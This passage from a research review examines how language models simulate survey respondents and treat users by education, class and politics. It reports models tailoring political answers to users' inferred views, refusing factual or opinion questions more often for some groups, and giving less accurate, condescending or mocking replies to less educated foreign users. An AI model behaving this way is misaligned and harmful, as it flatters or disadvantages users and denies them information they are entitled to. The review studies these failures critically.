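Another likely cause of exaggeration is a political label in the prompt. All three studies that found exaggeration among Americans used one. Chen and colleagues gave the models each person's political views and party, Bang and colleagues gave party and ideology, and in the election simulation GPT-4o guessed the label itself. Wang and colleagues' profiles had no such label. "Conservative" indicates a person's opinion on abortion or gun permits much more directly than "high school diploma" does. When models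 answer questionnaires in a role, political labels also shift their answers much further than class labels do.

This can't be the whole explanation either, because Chen and colleagues still found exaggeration with the World Values Survey prompts, which had no political label. The eight earlier answers in Wang and colleagues' prompts are an unlikely cause, because removing them for seven of the models only lowered the median share of Pew differences reproduced from 42% to 40%.

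The choice of questions probably matters more. Wang and colleagues counted only questions on which the groups differed among real people, so they could not detect differences that appeared only in a model's answers. Chen and colleagues included questions on which people hardly differed. On the World Values Survey, depending on the model, up to 41% of comparisons showed a gap of at least 25 points in the model's answers and no more than 10 in people's. A model that produces a moderate gap on every question would lead to both findings. If it always puts graduates 15 points apart from non-graduates, the ratio of its gap to the real one is 0.5 where the real gap is 30 points and 5 where the real gap is 3.

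The two studies also treat reversed gaps differently. Suppose graduates are 5 points more supportive of a policy than non-graduates, but a model portrays them as 10 points less supportive than non-graduates. Chen and colleagues subtract the lowest group from the highest, whichever groups those are, so they would record a gap twice the real size. Wang and colleagues keep the direction, so they would record a ratio of −2, which lowers their typical ratio. This could affect many comparisons, because Sonnet often ranked the wrong group highest.

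Finally, keeping only a model's most probable answer, rather than its probabilities, can turn a small gap between groups into one of 100 points. Wang and colleagues used the probabilities for the downloadable models and warn that other methods might enlarge the small gaps they found. But the index was also positive when Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, so keeping only the most probable answer doesn't explain all of the exaggeration.

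For a role that gives only education and income, Wang and colleagues' results are the better guide to political attitudes, at least in the United States. They compared human and model answers for the same respondents, used many more respondents, and recorded the direction of differences between groups. Their results suggest that most models will understate differences in attitudes and sometimes reverse them. Exaggeration along party lines becomes more likely once the role includes a party or an ideology. The election simulation suggests that this can happen even when the model has to guess the ideology.

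### Too little disagreement within groups

Whether they exaggerate or flatten the differences between groups, many models leave out much of the disagreement within each group. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, studied this with GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They built 395 roles from the combinations of sex, race, education and religion in the 2020 American National Election Studies, and asked the models to answer in each role about abortion and policy towards unauthorised immigrants.

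A group counted as nearly unanimous if more than 95% of its members gave the same answer. For the models, the measure was the probability of each answer instead of a count of replies.

| Nearly unanimous groups | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | close to 100% |

The real contrast is probably larger than the table suggests. The survey had about 6,500 respondents in 395 groups, an average of 16 each, and many groups were much smaller. A group of one person is always unanimous, so the human figures overstate how much people with the same background agree.

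The role's religion had a particularly strong effect. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 only sex, race and education, its most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When they added religion, the most common answer across all roles was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest, or to save the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer, and less than a quarter chose the second. Adding a label can change a model's overall results because each label can produce a different stereotype, whereas dividing the same survey respondents into smaller groups can't change their total.

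Li and colleagues suggest that models answer this way because their training rewards accuracy. If a share *p*₁ of a group holds the most common opinion, and a model gives each opinion *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, its expected rate of matches is

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ ≤ *p*₁

The model reaches the maximum, *p*₁, by always giving the most common answer.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies only to some kinds of training. When a model learns to predict text, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model minimises this penalty by matching the real frequencies, so a 70–30 split should stay 70–30. Later training on human ratings is more likely to distort this split, because it can reward one preferred answer. Santurkar and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the OpenAI model that put more than 99% of its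 probability on one option had gone through such training. The models in the newer study were also not especially accurate. On abortion, GPT-4 matched 55% of answers when every group counted equally, while always giving each group's real majority answer would have matched 77%.

Giving a model more information about each person may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 Pew Research Center study that created "digital twins" of Pew's own survey panel. Pew gave a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, and had it fill in new questionnaires as that person. They cite Pew's report as evidence that models rely too heavily on demographic identity, and that drawing one answer per twin can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. In a separate explainer, Pew says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent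 Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

Even a very detailed profile may not help much. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared Americans with their digital twins in 19 studies, and the twins reproduced individual answers with 75% accuracy. Wang and colleagues, citing a later version of this work, report that twins built from hundreds of a person's answers still responded much like twins built from demographics alone.

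### Adding opinions that break with the party

Bang and colleagues tried to restore the missing disagreement by changing the role given to the model. They started from the well-known finding in political science that most people form opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged hold consistently liberal or conservative views. The models gave almost every simulated person consistent views. Across three models and three American surveys, opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people.

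Making the answers more random weakens these correlations but also makes the simulated people less consistent than real people. In one survey, respondents moved to the other side of an issue in 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later. When Bang and colleagues used methods such as a higher temperature or an instruction to be less predictable, the simulated people from Qwen3.8-27B switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases.

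So they gave each synthetic respondent lasting differences, which they call latent predispositions. They drew these at random instead of taking them from the real person's answers:

- **Political engagement:** 25% of the respondents follow politics closely, 35% follow it to some extent and 40% rarely do.
- **Values:** each respondent considers tradition, security, achievement and three other values very, somewhat or not very important.
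- **Departures from the party line:** on a given issue, a respondent may be somewhat or noticeably more liberal or conservative than others with the same general politics. Highly engaged respondents have no such departures. Those with little interest in politics have them on about four issues in five.

A Democrat who rarely follows politics might therefore be more conservative than other Democrats on taxes but more liberal on the climate, and would stay that way in every answer. Bang and colleagues then made the model's preferred answers more probable to make respondents more consistent, and adjusted the results to match real surveys for each party.

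With these changes, Qwen's correlations between unrelated subjects fell to 1.10 times the human level in one survey, close to the ratio of 1.06 between two samples of real people. Qwen's simulated respondents switched sides in 7.4% of cases. At a similar level of consistency, the method reproduced the correlations between answers better than every alternative in all six combinations of survey and downloadable model.

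It worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had exaggerated most. After adjustment to the party results, simply telling the model that real people often hold mixed views gave more realistic correlations. The researchers found that GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure to every question on a subject, which made the answers within each subject too consistent. For example, a role that was more conservative on taxes became more conservative on every tax question.

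The adjustment also guarantees a correct gap between parties, so an accurate gap is no evidence that the model represents the parties accurately. Bang and colleagues did not test gaps by education or income. They drew the departures without regard to education, so the departures would probably increase disagreement among non-graduates but leave the gap between them and graduates about the same. That would lower η² without correcting an education gap that was too wide or too narrow. Adjusting that gap in the same way would require real survey results broken down by education.

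## Political answers to users who state their class or education

If a user mentions her degree and then asks whether the country should admit more refugees, the model has no reason to answer her differently from a user who left school at 16. The two answers should therefore be the same, however much real graduates and non-graduates disagree. If the answers differ in the same direction as the two groups' views, that suggests the model is accommodating the views it expects each user to hold.

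Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, attributes accommodation to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and human raters rank them. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with it. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the chatbot learns to agree with users.

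A model can agree with a user's stated opinion directly, but to adapt its political answers to a user's education, it has to associate that education with a political view and then move towards that view. A model that readily agrees with users' stated opinions could therefore still answer graduates like everyone else, if it doesn't associate a degree with a political view.

### A degree compared with the word "liberal"

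In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested education directly by placing short first-person biographies before questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One biography describes a liberal Black man in his 40s with a secondary education. The 2,700 biographies covered every combination of three political positions, ten racial or ethnic groups, three genders, six ages and five levels of education. With 116 usable questions, that came to about 313,000 prompts per model.

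Among real people, graduates also differ from non-graduates in age, race and politics. In this design, every education level appears equally often with every other trait, so those traits cannot explain an effect of education. The models chose one of five answers to each question, which the researchers scored on a five-point scale, with higher scores for more liberal answers. The table shows the difference in score between answers to liberal and conservative users, then the effect of each education level relative to secondary education.

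| Model | Liberal minus conservative | No formal education | Undergraduate degree | Postgraduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 0.83 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.15 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 | −0.12 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.12 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.47 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
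| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.62 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

All eight models gave slightly more liberal answers to postgraduates than to people with a secondary education. Among voters, postgraduates are also more liberal. But the effects are tiny. The largest difference between answers to a postgraduate and to someone with no formal education was 0.17 points, in DeepSeek. By comparison, replacing one side's vocabulary in the question with the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", moved answers by an average of 0.74 points.

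Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also report partial eta-squared, a version of η² that controls for the other traits, the topic and the country. In the six models with downloadable weights, it ranged from 0.124 to 0.370 for stated ideology, but was at most 0.019 for any other trait and at most 0.004 for education. In Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, education's value rounds to zero.

With 300,000 answers, almost any difference is statistically significant. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, accounting for the fact that the same questions and biographies appeared many times. After this correction, 20 of the 24 education effects in the downloadable models remained significant, but none of the four in Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

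One would expect a small effect even from a model that accommodates users a lot. Suppose a model's answers to liberals and conservatives differ by 1 point, and it treats graduates as 15 percentage points more likely to be liberal, which matches the education gap in the 2024 vote for Harris. Its answers to graduates would then be 0.15 points more liberal. The table shows smaller effects for an undergraduate degree, from 0.00 to 0.09 points.

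One reason may be that every biography also gave the user's political position, even if that position was neutral. When a biography already says a user is conservative, her degree adds little information about her politics. Education could have a larger effect when users mention it without mentioning their politics, which is probably more common in real conversations. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues estimated a single effect of education across liberal, neutral and conservative users, so their results don't show whether stating a political position reduces that effect.

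The study also did not test any aspect of class other than education, because no biography mentioned a job or an income. Its ten topics include immigration, abortion, gun control and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and the closest to an economic topic is healthcare and public services. These topics suit a test of education better than a test of income, and the results provide little evidence about whether rich and poor users would get different answers about a wealth tax.

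### Users who get no answer

A model can also treat users unequally by refusing some more often than others. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no usable answer to 17.9% of the biography prompts on the first attempt, and to 72% of those about abortion. It refused conservative users 25.5% of the time, liberal users 16.2% and neutral users 11.9%. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives 13.5% of the time and liberals 3.1%.

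Education made less difference. Refusal rates varied by 2 to 6 points across education levels in Llama 4 Scout and an older Llama model, and by at most about 5 points in GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of the main biography results because only 59% of its prompts produced a rating within six attempts. Most of its other replies were overviews of the issue with no option selected.

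Such refusals could distort the comparison of the remaining answers. To check, the researchers kept only the questions and biographies for which a model had answered both the liberal and the conservative version of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5's gap between the two versions fell only from 0.62 to 0.58 points.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which users revealed their views on a topic through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted a reply that took no position as a refusal, even if it discussed the issue at length. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position with every kind of user and shifted it towards the user's view, while Gemma 4 refused everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

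An average score would hide most of this. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system could average 5 by refusing to answer anyone, by giving everyone the same balanced answer, or by telling each side what it wants to hear.

Claude Haiku refused conservatives most often, whereas Claude Opus answered them most often. The two tests used different models, questions and definitions of a refusal, so either pattern could be specific to its test. Timoneda's users revealed their political views, not their jobs or schooling. A test of class would also need to count refusals, because a model could give cleaners and surgeons the same answers on average but answer one group far more often.

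### The presumed questioner

A no-role baseline prompt includes no information about the user, but the model may still infer something about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models lean left on standard tests partly because they adapt their answers to an inferred questioner, someone like a university researcher.

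Researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no user description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When "progressive Democrat" replaced "conservative Republican", it rose to between 85% and 93%. The move to the right was eight times as large as the move to the left, measured by the distance between distributions of answers.

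Törnberg and Schimmel also tried three descriptions that don't mention politics on the 30 most partisan questions. The table shows how much further each description moved the models' answers away from Democrats' answers, averaged over the six models.

| Description of the user | Change in distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Student doing civics homework | −0.008 |
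| Retiree filling in a survey | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American | +0.035 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

"Student" and "retiree" are the closest this experiment comes to social positions, but they describe stages of life more than class. Neither specifies an income, occupation or level of education. Their effects are small, like those of education in the biographies. These effects may also vary by model, since GPT-5 alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the average shift for "ordinary American".

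An alternative explanation is that the model itself leans left and drops that lean when a user turns out to be conservative. Both explanations predict the lopsided shifts, because a model that already answers like a Democrat has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel offer three more pieces of evidence that the model is answering a presumed questioner, but the alternative can also explain each of them.

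They found that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right for a conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80 across only six models. In their view, a model with a fixed ideology should resist this shift. But, as with political roles, models that start further left have further to move to reach the same conservative position, so the starting points alone could produce the correlation, whatever caused them.

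They also had the models guess which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no user description, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. This is the most direct evidence for their argument, but a model that gives the Democratic answer itself may default to it when guessing what the questioner wants.

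When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of cases. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed this person at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel note that the public, by contrast, often sees such people as left-leaning.

The three non-political descriptions are a better test, and they favor the rival reading. If the lean came mainly from the model assuming that the questioner is a left-leaning researcher, it should largely disappear when the prompt describes the questioner as a retiree with a postal survey. The answers moved by 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. The model might also assume that retirees and ordinary Americans want Democratic answers, but it would be odd for it to have learned this about retirees. Timoneda's conversations about climate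 change also support the rival reading, since five of the six systems kept to the scientific consensus for every user, including sceptics.

One result from the biographies fits the idea of a presumed questioner better. In six of the eight models, answers to liberal users differed more from answers to politically neutral users than answers to conservative users did. For GPT-6 Luna, the shifts were 0.51 points for liberals and 0.17 for conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel found larger shifts for conservatives, but their baseline was a prompt with no user description. Describing the user as neutral may therefore move answers to the right, as it would if models otherwise presumed a liberal. Or it may just encourage models to pick the middle option.

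Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge they haven't shown that the lean would disappear with a truly neutral prompt. Their experiment establishes that a model's position on a questionnaire poorly predicts the answers a conservative user will get. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the position comes from the model's inference about who is asking.

### Who the user is and what the user thinks

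Users often reveal a background and an opinion together, and a model could adjust its answer to either. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues wrote prompts that contained a description of the user's political type, a first-person argument, both or neither. All four versions also included the same short, invented news item with evidence for both sides. In one such item, a city raises its minimum wage, after which low-paid workers earn 20% more per hour and 12% of small businesses move to neighbouring areas. Thirteen models commented on the news, and three models scored the comments from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right.

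Every model's answers moved towards the politics of the described user, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The researchers compared models by subtracting the average shift for left-wing users or arguments from the average shift for right-wing ones.

| Model | Gap from the user's political type | Gap from the user's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
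| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi followed the description closely but moved against the argument, becoming more left-wing when the user argued for the right. Llama and Mistral responded more to the argument. Across all 13 models, those that followed descriptions most tended to follow arguments least (rank correlation −0.76). A test that gives models only a user's opinions would therefore make Kimi look independent of the user.

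A description of the user and an argument from the user together had about as much effect as the stronger of the two alone. When they conflicted, some models followed the description rather than the view the user had just argued for. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right and gpt-oss-120b's moved 6.8.

Shifts caused by the description were also harder to notice than those caused by an argument. When the prompt contained neither, the judges marked 18% of comments as treating one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 30% with a description and 38% with an argument. The share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 20% with a description and 28% with an argument.

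These results can't be applied directly to class, because the descriptions came from a Pew typology of nine political groups. The summary for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions age, race and religion, but also support for Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. The prompts also told the model that it was providing an analysis for this user and had to give an opinion without mentioning the user's background. This is close to asking for tailored answers, which may explain the large shifts. The method can still be applied to class, and such a test should vary the user's background and stated opinion separately.

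### "I am" and "You are"

User descriptions in a questionnaire can be ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, but a model might read it as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift they found in models' answers probably comes from models treating the description as an instruction. Giving a model the same identity twice, once as the user's and once as a role to play, helps show how much this ambiguity affects its answers.

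In their study of environmental attitudes, Kunkel and colleagues compared giving an identity to the model with giving it to the user, using six pairs of prompts such as "You are the CFO of a large corporation" and "I am the CFO of a large corporation". GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 changed their answers more when the model had the identity. Grok 4.1 moved by an average of 2.03 points in that case and 1.63 when the user had it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved more when the user had the identity. All three models changed their answers for users by at least 0.7 points, so the effect of an "I am" prompt is not just a weaker version of the effect of a "You are" prompt.

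Four of the six identities were social positions: the chief financial officer, a start-up founder, a scientist and a sustainability manager. The other two were an economically liberal politician and an employee of an organisation for social and environmental justice, whose jobs more or less imply their politics. These two had clearer effects. The politician identity lowered the models' scores and the employee identity raised them. Scores for the financial officer and the founder stayed closer to the baseline, though often somewhat below it.

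None of the identities was working class or had little education, so the comparison can't show a gap between classes. It covers only people in professional or senior positions, who differ more in occupation than in education. Every prompt also said that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city, so the "You are" prompts contained both a role and a user.

GPT-5.2's average position over all six identities differed by only 0.10 points between the two wordings, which Kunkel and colleagues take as a sign that the wording hardly matters to this model. But the wording does matter, because GPT-5.2's individual shifts were little more than half as large for users as in the other wording. The average hides this difference because opposite shifts cancel out. If the campaigner moved a score up by 2 points and the politician moved it down by 2, the average would be the same as if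 each had moved it by 1.

### Facts, refusals and tone for less educated users

The answers so far have been opinions, and two users could reasonably hear different arguments about those. But a less educated user who gets a worse answer to a factual question is at a disadvantage. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether this happens with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question, using 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

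To isolate the effect of education, the study used two pairs of biographies, one describing an American and the other an Iranian. Within each pair, the biographies shared the same hobbies and other details and used very similar language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | American, high education | American, low education | Iranian, high education | Iranian, low education |
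|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Claude was about 2.4 points less accurate for the less educated American than for the educated one on both sets of questions. Between the two Iranians, the difference was 11 points on misconceptions and more than 25 on science, so low education reduced Claude's accuracy mainly when combined with a foreign nationality. Llama's science score fell sharply with each of the four biographies, and fell further for the educated American than for the less educated one,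 so education can't be the main reason.

With another set of biographies, scores fell more widely for less educated users. GPT-4's science score, for example, fell from 96% to 93–94%. But the biographies of educated users came from real doctoral students, while GPT-4 wrote those of less educated users. The two groups therefore differed in writing style as well as education. Style can also suggest a background, so the matched pairs are better evidence for the effect of education.

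Poole-Dayan and colleagues also counted refusals, meaning replies that chose none of the options. Claude refused less educated users who were not native English speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than they refused anyone else. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in less than 1% of its replies to educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English or a rural American accent.

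Claude refused to discuss several subjects that touch on politics (nuclear power, weapons, drugs, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001), as well as anatomy and women's health, with less educated users from Iran or Russia. These refusals could be due to nationality as much as schooling. The questions had factual answers and did not require Claude to take sides, but someone who can't get a basic fact about nuclear power from a chatbot is less able to judge an argument about energy policy.

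All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The biographies that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used give a partial check on refusals for political opinion questions. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of those prompts at the first attempt, with little variation by education. In Suresh's experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got perfect mathematics scores, which is somewhat reassuring about accuracy, but the models were playing the student. Solving a problem in character is a different task from explaining something to a user who says she left school early. Neither experiment measured condescension.

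## Labels, names and writing style as signs of social background

In the biography experiments, users stated their highest qualification before asking a question. Real users seldom do this, but they may give a name, mention a job or write in a way that suggests how long they spent at school, and a model could respond to any of these. Researchers can also assign a role in different ways, by giving the model a label, a name or an interview to continue. Two large comparisons show that these signals don't all have the same effect, although both varied characteristics such as race and gender, not class.

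### Nine ways to assign the same role

Lutz and colleagues reviewed the prompts in 47 earlier papers and found that they differed in format and in how they signalled the group. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or present an interview in which the person has already stated her ethnicity and gender and the model gives her next answer. It can signal the group with a plain description, a form-like entry ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The researchers tested all nine pairings of format and signal on five open models, using 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender.

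They first had the models write self-descriptions and social media profiles in each role. To measure stereotyping, they counted words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a white or male reference group, such as "resilience" for Black women. Not every such word is a stereotype, but a long list suggests that the model is writing about the group more than about a person. Names and the interview format produced the shortest lists in all five models. When asked to think of a Hispanic person, Gemma 3 27B wrote 69.5% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompts were in English. When the prompt used a surname or an interview, it wrote all of them in English.

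Names did not make simulated survey answers more accurate, at least in OLMo 2 7B, the model whose answers came closest to those of real Americans. Its average distance from their answers was 0.12 when the prompt was an interview that stated the person's group, and 0.14 for the other seven prompt types, including an interview that gave only a name. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. A prompt that makes self-descriptions less stereotyped therefore doesn't necessarily make political answers more accurate.

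Lutz and colleagues suggest that their findings on format could extend to education, but they did not test this. The interview format would be easy to adapt, since an interviewee can state her job and the age she left school. Names are less promising, because a title and surname indicate gender and ethnicity but give little indication of class. Models can also misread names. One described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris, although the researchers had chosen the surname as typical of Black Americans.

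### Six signs of the same user

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, made a similar comparison of ways to give a model information about the user. They tested seven models with ten types of user, each defined by gender, race or age, and signalled the type in six ways. Four of these stated the type or gave a typical name, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two put an earlier conversation before the question, either from a real person in the group or from a language model playing one. They used 1,666 questions and collected more than 10 million answers.

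The answers produced with the six cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but this doesn't mean the cues are interchangeable, because correlations can be this high simply because the questions differ. If a model recommends a doctor for chest pain but not for a mild cold, whatever the cue, its answers will correlate strongly across cues even if one cue makes it treat men and women differently.

Claims about bias depend on those differences between groups, which varied with the cue. The researchers made 24 comparisons for each cue, covering eight tasks and three characteristics. Groups received significantly different answers in 20 of the 24 when users stated the characteristic in their message, in 9 when the cue was a real conversation, and in only 1 when it was a name in the system prompt. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as real conversations in only two of those nine cases. The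 choice of cue could therefore change a study's conclusion from almost no bias, if it tested only names, to bias almost everywhere, if it tested only stated characteristics.

Two of the tasks were political. One had 100 yes-or-no questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, and the other had 166 requests to write about political issues. These tasks showed fewer differences than the others, and all of those differences appeared when users stated their characteristics. When users said they were non-binary, the models gave the liberal answer 4.2 percentage points more often than when users said they were men. The difference was 0.7 points when the cue was a real conversation and 0.1 points when it was a name in the user's message, although a name is a poor sign that someone is non-binary. Each combination of group and cue had about 10,500 answers to the yes-or-no questions, so a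 difference of 3 points would probably have shown up.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that when a user mentions a personal characteristic for no obvious reason, models treat it as a request for a tailored answer. If that also applies to education, it may have even smaller effects in ordinary conversations than a stated degree had in the biography experiments. But Weeber and colleagues did not vary class or control for the socioeconomic status of the people whose conversations they used.

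Indirect signs can also affect a model's answers when stating a characteristic outright leads it to refuse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found that GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when its memory of the user listed favourite sports, it did choose between pairs of occupations, recommending the stereotypically male one in 82.7% of cases for fans of typically male sports and 62.5% for fans of typically female ones. A model that refuses to discuss what working-class people should think about a tax could still be influenced by hints that its user is working class.

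### How people of different status write to chatbots

Writing style can reveal a user's class only if people of different classes write to chatbots differently. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, so the study measures subjective social status. The researchers called the bottom three rungs lower class, the top three upper class and the rest middle class.

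Prompts from the lower group averaged 27.0 words, versus 22.3 in the middle group and 18.4 in the upper group. The lower group's words were slightly more concrete, at 2.66 on a five-point scale compared with 2.57 for the upper group. Greetings and thanks appeared in 6.3% of the lower group's prompts and 4.3% of the upper group's, but that difference could be due to chance.

The subjects of the prompts are a stronger sign of social background. When asking about money, people in the lower group asked how to reduce debt, while people in the upper group asked how long to invest for. The upper group also used chatbots more often, and more for work.

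The study suggests that a single prompt gives a model limited information about its writer's status. The researchers trained a simple program to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt. It scored 39 out of 100 on a measure that gives all three classes equal weight, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. The study did not look at the chatbots' replies, and it wasn't about politics.

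Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues found that models adjust their style only slightly to people of different status, and that how they adjust it depends on whether the prompt names the status. They used 3,677 Reddit posts and the captions of 1,094 YouTube videos, some from communities about poverty or frugality and others from communities about pursuits such as golf and sailing. They had four models, including GPT-5, continue each text from its first 25 words, then compared the results with the real continuations on 94 measures of style.

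The researchers gave the models three instructions. The first asked only for a continuation, the second asked for the same style and tone, and the third also said whether the writer was of lower or upper socioeconomic status. The first two produced much the same text. Naming the status made the models distinguish more between the groups, but often wrongly. Real upper-status writers used slightly longer words than lower-status ones. Without the status label, the models used words of similar length for both groups, and with it they exaggerated the real difference. Mistral and Qwen also wrote longer texts for upper-status writers, although real upper-status writers wrote shorter texts than lower-status ones.

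As in the comparison of six cues, a stated label had effects that natural language alone did not, though this study measured style, not political opinion. The results also don't show that the models missed the clues, since a model might recognise a writer's background without imitating it. The researchers inferred status from a community's subject, which can be wrong because, for example, not everyone who posts about golf is rich.

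### Political arguments from experts and everyone else

One experiment connects signs of education with a political outcome. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), four open models from the Qwen and Llama families took a position on each statement of the Political Compass Test. Another model, playing a user, then argued with them for five turns.

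The simulated users had one of five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, and one of three levels of "competence". Users at the low level wrote one or two short, informal sentences based on common sense. Those at the moderate level wrote three to five sentences, like someone who follows the news. Those at the expert level wrote as "highly educated" participants, using five to seven sentences and citing at least one thinker, theory, institution, body of research or historical case. No users stated their political orientation, so the models could infer it only from their arguments.

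In one version, the users took whichever side suited their politics. In another, the researchers assigned the side, so a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because of the burden on workers. The researchers also replayed 5,376 real debates from the website Debate.org, with a model in the opponent's place.

An argument counted as accepted if the model endorsed it without a meaningful reservation. A conversion meant that the model began on the side opposite the user's and ended on the user's side. The table shows differences in percentage points, adjusted for the users' other characteristics.

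| Setting | Acceptance, left minus right | Acceptance, expert minus low | Conversion, left minus right | Conversion, expert minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real debates | 7.6 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Simulated, user chose the side | 36.5 | 2.1 | 26.6 | 6.1 |
| Simulated, researchers assigned the side | 13.6 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Ideology affected conversion far more than competence did when users chose their own side, partly because left-wing users often defended positions the models already held. With assigned sides, ideology and competence had nearly the same effect. The real debates are less reliable on this point because only 3.1% of their messages were at expert level.

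Most of the competence gap is between low-competence and moderately competent users. When users were assigned a side, the models accepted experts' arguments only 0.9 points more often than those of moderately competent users, but accepted low-competence users' arguments 8.2 points less often. When users chose their side, the models accepted experts' arguments slightly less often than those of moderately competent users.

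The levels differ in length, vocabulary and evidence as well as apparent schooling, so these figures should not be read as a penalty for having little education. A well-supported argument arguably deserves more acceptance than a slogan. When Elbouanani and colleagues controlled for the length of the last message, the gap between left and right barely changed and the competence estimates moved modestly, but length is only one of the differences between the levels.

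The low-competence profile, with its one or two short sentences, may also misrepresent how less educated people argue. In *The AI Gap*, people who placed themselves low on the social status ladder wrote longer prompts than those at the top. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns subjective status rather than education, and ordinary requests rather than political arguments.

### Reading a model's estimate of the user

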